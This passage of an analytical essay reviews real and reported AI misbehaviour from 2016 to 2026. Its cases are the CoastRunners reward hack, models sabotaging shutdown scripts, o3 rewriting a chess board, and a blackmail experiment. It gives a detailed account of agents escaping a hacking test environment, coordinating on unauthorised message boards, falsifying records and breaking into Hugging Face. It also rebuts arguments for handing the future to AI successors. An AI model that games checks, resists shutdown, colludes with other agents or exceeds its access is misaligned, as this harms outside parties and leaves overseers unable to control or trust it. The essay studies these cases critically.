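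Ćirković argues against Becker that nobody can consistently both call superintelligence an impossible fantasy and demand massive regulation to prevent it. The same objection need not apply to Torres, because people can have good reason to stop a project that will fail if the attempt does harm. For example, a town may forbid an alchemist to boil mercury without believing that he will make gold.

### The charge in politics

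The charge has spread beyond academic critics. It came up at a hearing of the US House of Representatives in May 2025. That September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference that Americanism and the transhumanist revolution could not coexist. Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. Ćirković thinks that the conservative resistance of Kass and Fukuyama is mostly over and that critics on the left have taken its place, but Hawley's speech and Leo's encyclical suggest that the older opposition has continued and is now directed at AI.

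The charge suits politicians because it lets them blame people for an impersonal process, but it can also mislead them. A company may replace workers because software is cheaper, even if its directors have no opinion about posthumans. A law against an ideology would not affect such a company, whereas rules about automation or dangerous systems would apply whatever its owners believe.

### Who defends replacement openly

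Some people do openly defend replacement, and the charge fits them. The economist Robin Hanson borrowed Moravec's phrase for the title of a 2023 essay, "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children". In a passage that Ćirković quotes with approval, Hanson says that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", and that natural selection does not favour people who fight their descendants for being strange. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines through rewards, argued in a talk the same year, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for the handover and not resist it. Daniel Faggella, who organises events on the subject, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future.

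Other evidence is second-hand. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, which The Guardian published in May 2026, opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. The account is one guest's paraphrase of an unnamed host, so it is evidence that such talk happens but not of how common it is.

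Hanson's appeal to evolution does not support his conclusion. Natural selection favours the spread of genes, and an AI carries none of ours. Even if selection did favour handing over to machines, that would not make it right, any more than selection for aggression makes aggression right. Faggella makes a better argument for succession, that the worth of a life matters regardless of its species. Someone who accepts this still needs a reason to think that the successors would be conscious, because machines that were intelligent but not conscious would have no experiences to value. There is not yet an agreed test for whether a machine is conscious.

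## What AI systems have done, set against the film and the theory, 2016–2026

Transhumanists and their critics argued mostly about machines nobody had built, while researchers were seeing real AI systems do things their makers did not want. To compare these cases with the film and the theory, we have to ask what each system was pursuing, whether it showed hostility and whether people kept control. We also have to consider more ordinary explanations, because a system that has only received confusing instructions can seem rebellious.

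### A boat that never finished the race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play a boat-racing video game. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The reward was the game's score, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

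In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by finishing the course. An AI agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a boat that races properly hits 40 targets worth 10 points each, earning 400 points. A boat that circles hits three targets every eight seconds, earning 450 points in a two-minute game. A 100-point bonus for finishing would make racing the better choice, but if the game were lengthened to three minutes, circling would earn 660 points and beat racing's 500.

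DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a "shaping" reward, which designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless they measure progress and take points away when progress is lost. A boat that gained 10 points for each stretch it advanced and lost 10 for each stretch it fell back would earn nothing by going in a circle, because it would end where it began.

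The agent had a misspecified goal and pursued it well. It showed no sign of hostility to the other boats, which were only obstacles. People kept full control because the agent could act only inside the game, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. The case resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but it is not evidence that a machine would resist correction.

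### Tests of shutdown and conflicting goals

Resistance to shutdown became easier to test with large language models because researchers can tell a model in words that a shutdown is coming. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave such models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that they counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

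Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. One model did so in 97 per cent of trials in the most extreme condition. But the rate depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

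The maths test resembles the theoretical case of a system that avoids shutdown because being shut down would prevent it from finishing its task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that such a test might support. The weakest is that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations. A stronger claim is that some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown unless people take substantial steps to prevent it. The strongest is that they will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A maths test can establish the first claim. The third concerns a very different situation, in which a model would have far more reason to stop and its developers would have had far more reason to train it to do so.

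*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) questions how researchers interpret even the simpler results. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, compares these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, analysed them systematically, and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without noticing.

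Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, relies on anecdotes. They also say that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory behind them is weak, and that researchers exaggerate what the findings mean. Newspapers then add references to Skynet. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. A researcher had suggested using the hiring website and had operated it for the model.

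Summerfield and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the results of the shutdown tests. A model told to answer as many problems as possible and also to let itself be shut down has conflicting instructions, and it may waver between them. They imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. Nobody would call it a threat to humanity if the model sometimes recommended the second, although the conflict has the same structure. Researchers could run both versions to see whether a model ignores the second instruction equally often in each. If it did, its behaviour would have nothing special to do with survival.

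That experiment would help to explain the behaviour, but a machine that keeps going when an engineer needs it to stop could be dangerous whatever the reason. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that had learned to protect its task would need different training.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. In one well-known experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading about his affair. They point out that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach the goal. They are right that this tells us little about how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the comparison with actors is less reassuring once a model has real tools, because a model that plays a saboteur on a working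 computer network can do real damage.

One of the results they discuss is better supported. Researchers asked models to play chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. Summerfield and colleagues object that the researchers' definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones, but they accept that o3 often cheated. A goal it could not reach honestly was enough to make it cheat, without any desire to survive or to harm anyone. Summerfield and colleagues published their paper in July 2025, and a year later the same kind of pressure produced something much more serious.

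### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model and said the models had been running with reduced safeguards.

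The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working out what to do.

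ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the required way, and the agents' instructions did not allow any other way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

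Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have had perfect scores by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running.

The attack grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. METR used AI to classify the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of these agents had several.

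| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents seemed to act mainly to understand the scorer. Hostility towards people or Hugging Face is not among the listed reasons. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same article claimed that the AI did not know it was hacking, but METR's later evidence contradicts this. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "We should continue," after noting that the task was impossible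 and that its peers were joining in.

The agents lacked malice but still caused harm and acted dishonestly. One wrote an innocent description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR also found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all apparently small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. The agents raised ethical objections in their reasoning but seldom stopped because of them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

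### Resources without self-preservation

The theory of instrumental convergence explains part of this. Two-thirds of the sampled agents showed an interest in login details and extra computers, which are useful for many purposes, though their task was only to break into one program. The theory's prediction of self-preservation fits less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result, and one did so with a very large budget left.

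This is evidence against a simple survival instinct, but it is weaker than it looks. Many of the agents that volunteered to stop had already concluded that their own tasks were lost, so by their own assessment they gave up little. Their willingness to stop is also less reassuring than it would be in a single machine, because when hundreds of copies work on a shared aim, the others can continue after one is switched off.

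METR's account freely uses words such as "believed" and "altruism", a habit that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. Phrases like "We've found other agents!" are common in human writing, so a model's use of one does not show that it feels excited. Researchers also dispute how faithfully a chain of thought reflects what makes a model act. But however the agents' minds are interpreted, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and nobody had written a story to tempt them into it.

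There are other explanations for why so many agents joined. The faulty tasks rewarded only cheating. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some settings, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI had also switched off some of the filters that normally block hacking, to measure hacking ability. METR thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. If so, the incident is weak evidence about how those products behave, though it is still a good reason to worry about the systems companies run internally.

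### Who was in control

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their activity overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and on 6 July moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

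Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but does not know which. Hugging Face blocked the rest on 13 July. Skynet responded to an attempted shutdown by launching missiles, but in one of METR's examples, an agent that had lost its access assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

People could therefore still stop the agents, but they were slow to see that they needed to. Wiener had warned about this kind of delay. OpenAI told METR that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure in the six days after 13 July, a period that METR did not investigate.

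METR's investigation has other limits. The transcripts were so long that its researchers relied heavily on AI to read them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models in the attack. They found that it was unreliable and too readily adopted the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

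METR notes that other organisations' agents have also improvised message boards, and cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

Of all these cases, the attack comes closest to the film. The agents escaped from where people had put them, worked together and broke into other computers before their operators understood what was happening. But the film's explanation does not fit, because the agents were trying to pass a test. They did not treat humanity as an enemy, and they seem to have largely ignored people.

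### Whether stories about hostile AI shape the models

Language models are trained on film plot summaries, novels and forum arguments as well as textbooks. A model could therefore misbehave partly because its training text describes AI systems misbehaving. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch on different collections of text.

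All their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving, while the other's showed them facing the same kinds of temptation and behaving well.

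Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any safety training.

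| Text used in training | Questions covered by the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance.

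Developers normally follow this first stage with further training to make a model helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier to train away. In other versions of the experiment, they added the bad examples only towards the end of the first stage, and the harm lasted.

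None of this isolates the influence of fiction. The artificial documents included science-fiction passages and plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles and lectures. The filter removed neutral and technical writing about AI as well as frightening stories, so it is unclear which removal lowered the rate. Tice and colleagues tested friendly fiction separately, but not hostile fiction. They used more than 5,000 rewritten public-domain stories, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and these worked much less well than the direct examples.

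The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and training cost too much for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance. The study measured choices between two written answers, which are much easier to measure than behaviour over days of work with real tools. It is good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers such questions, but weak evidence that the *Terminator* films have made any large model dangerous.

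Training a machine on a film script could create a connection between the script and the future it describes, which complicates Yudkowsky's argument that there is none. The film could then cause bad behaviour, though it still would not reliably forecast it. The same would be true of serious warnings, since Tice and colleagues based their scenarios on well-known writing about AI safety. The bad examples had little effect, so this is a poor reason to stop publishing warnings. The results suggest that adding good examples to the training text would help more.

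### From incidents to a takeover

An incident gives a poor estimate of how often a system would behave badly elsewhere. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, about 2 per cent attacked Hugging Face. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Neither figure shows what agents would do if they had tasks they could complete, normal safeguards and no message board.

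Going from cheating to a takeover is an even larger step. A takeover would require systems that pursue a goal incompatible with human control and can keep people from stopping them until it is complete. The agents at OpenAI met the first condition for a few days and within a narrow task. They did not meet the second, because one company cut off their access to its systems within about two days of the main break-in. Their skill at finding weaknesses does not show that they could run power stations or defend themselves against governments.

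The absence of a takeover so far is not strong evidence of safety either. After 30,000 independent runs without a disaster, the risk per run could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A developer that runs millions of agents would need a far lower rate. The calculation also holds only if the runs are independent, but at OpenAI one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Later systems will also be more capable, so a clean record for today's models would not automatically apply to them.

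All these cases also involve systems that broke rules or failed to do what their makers intended. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, so tests of this kind could not detect it. Researchers would instead have to examine how much companies and governments still depend on people, and whether they could take back the decisions they have handed to AI.
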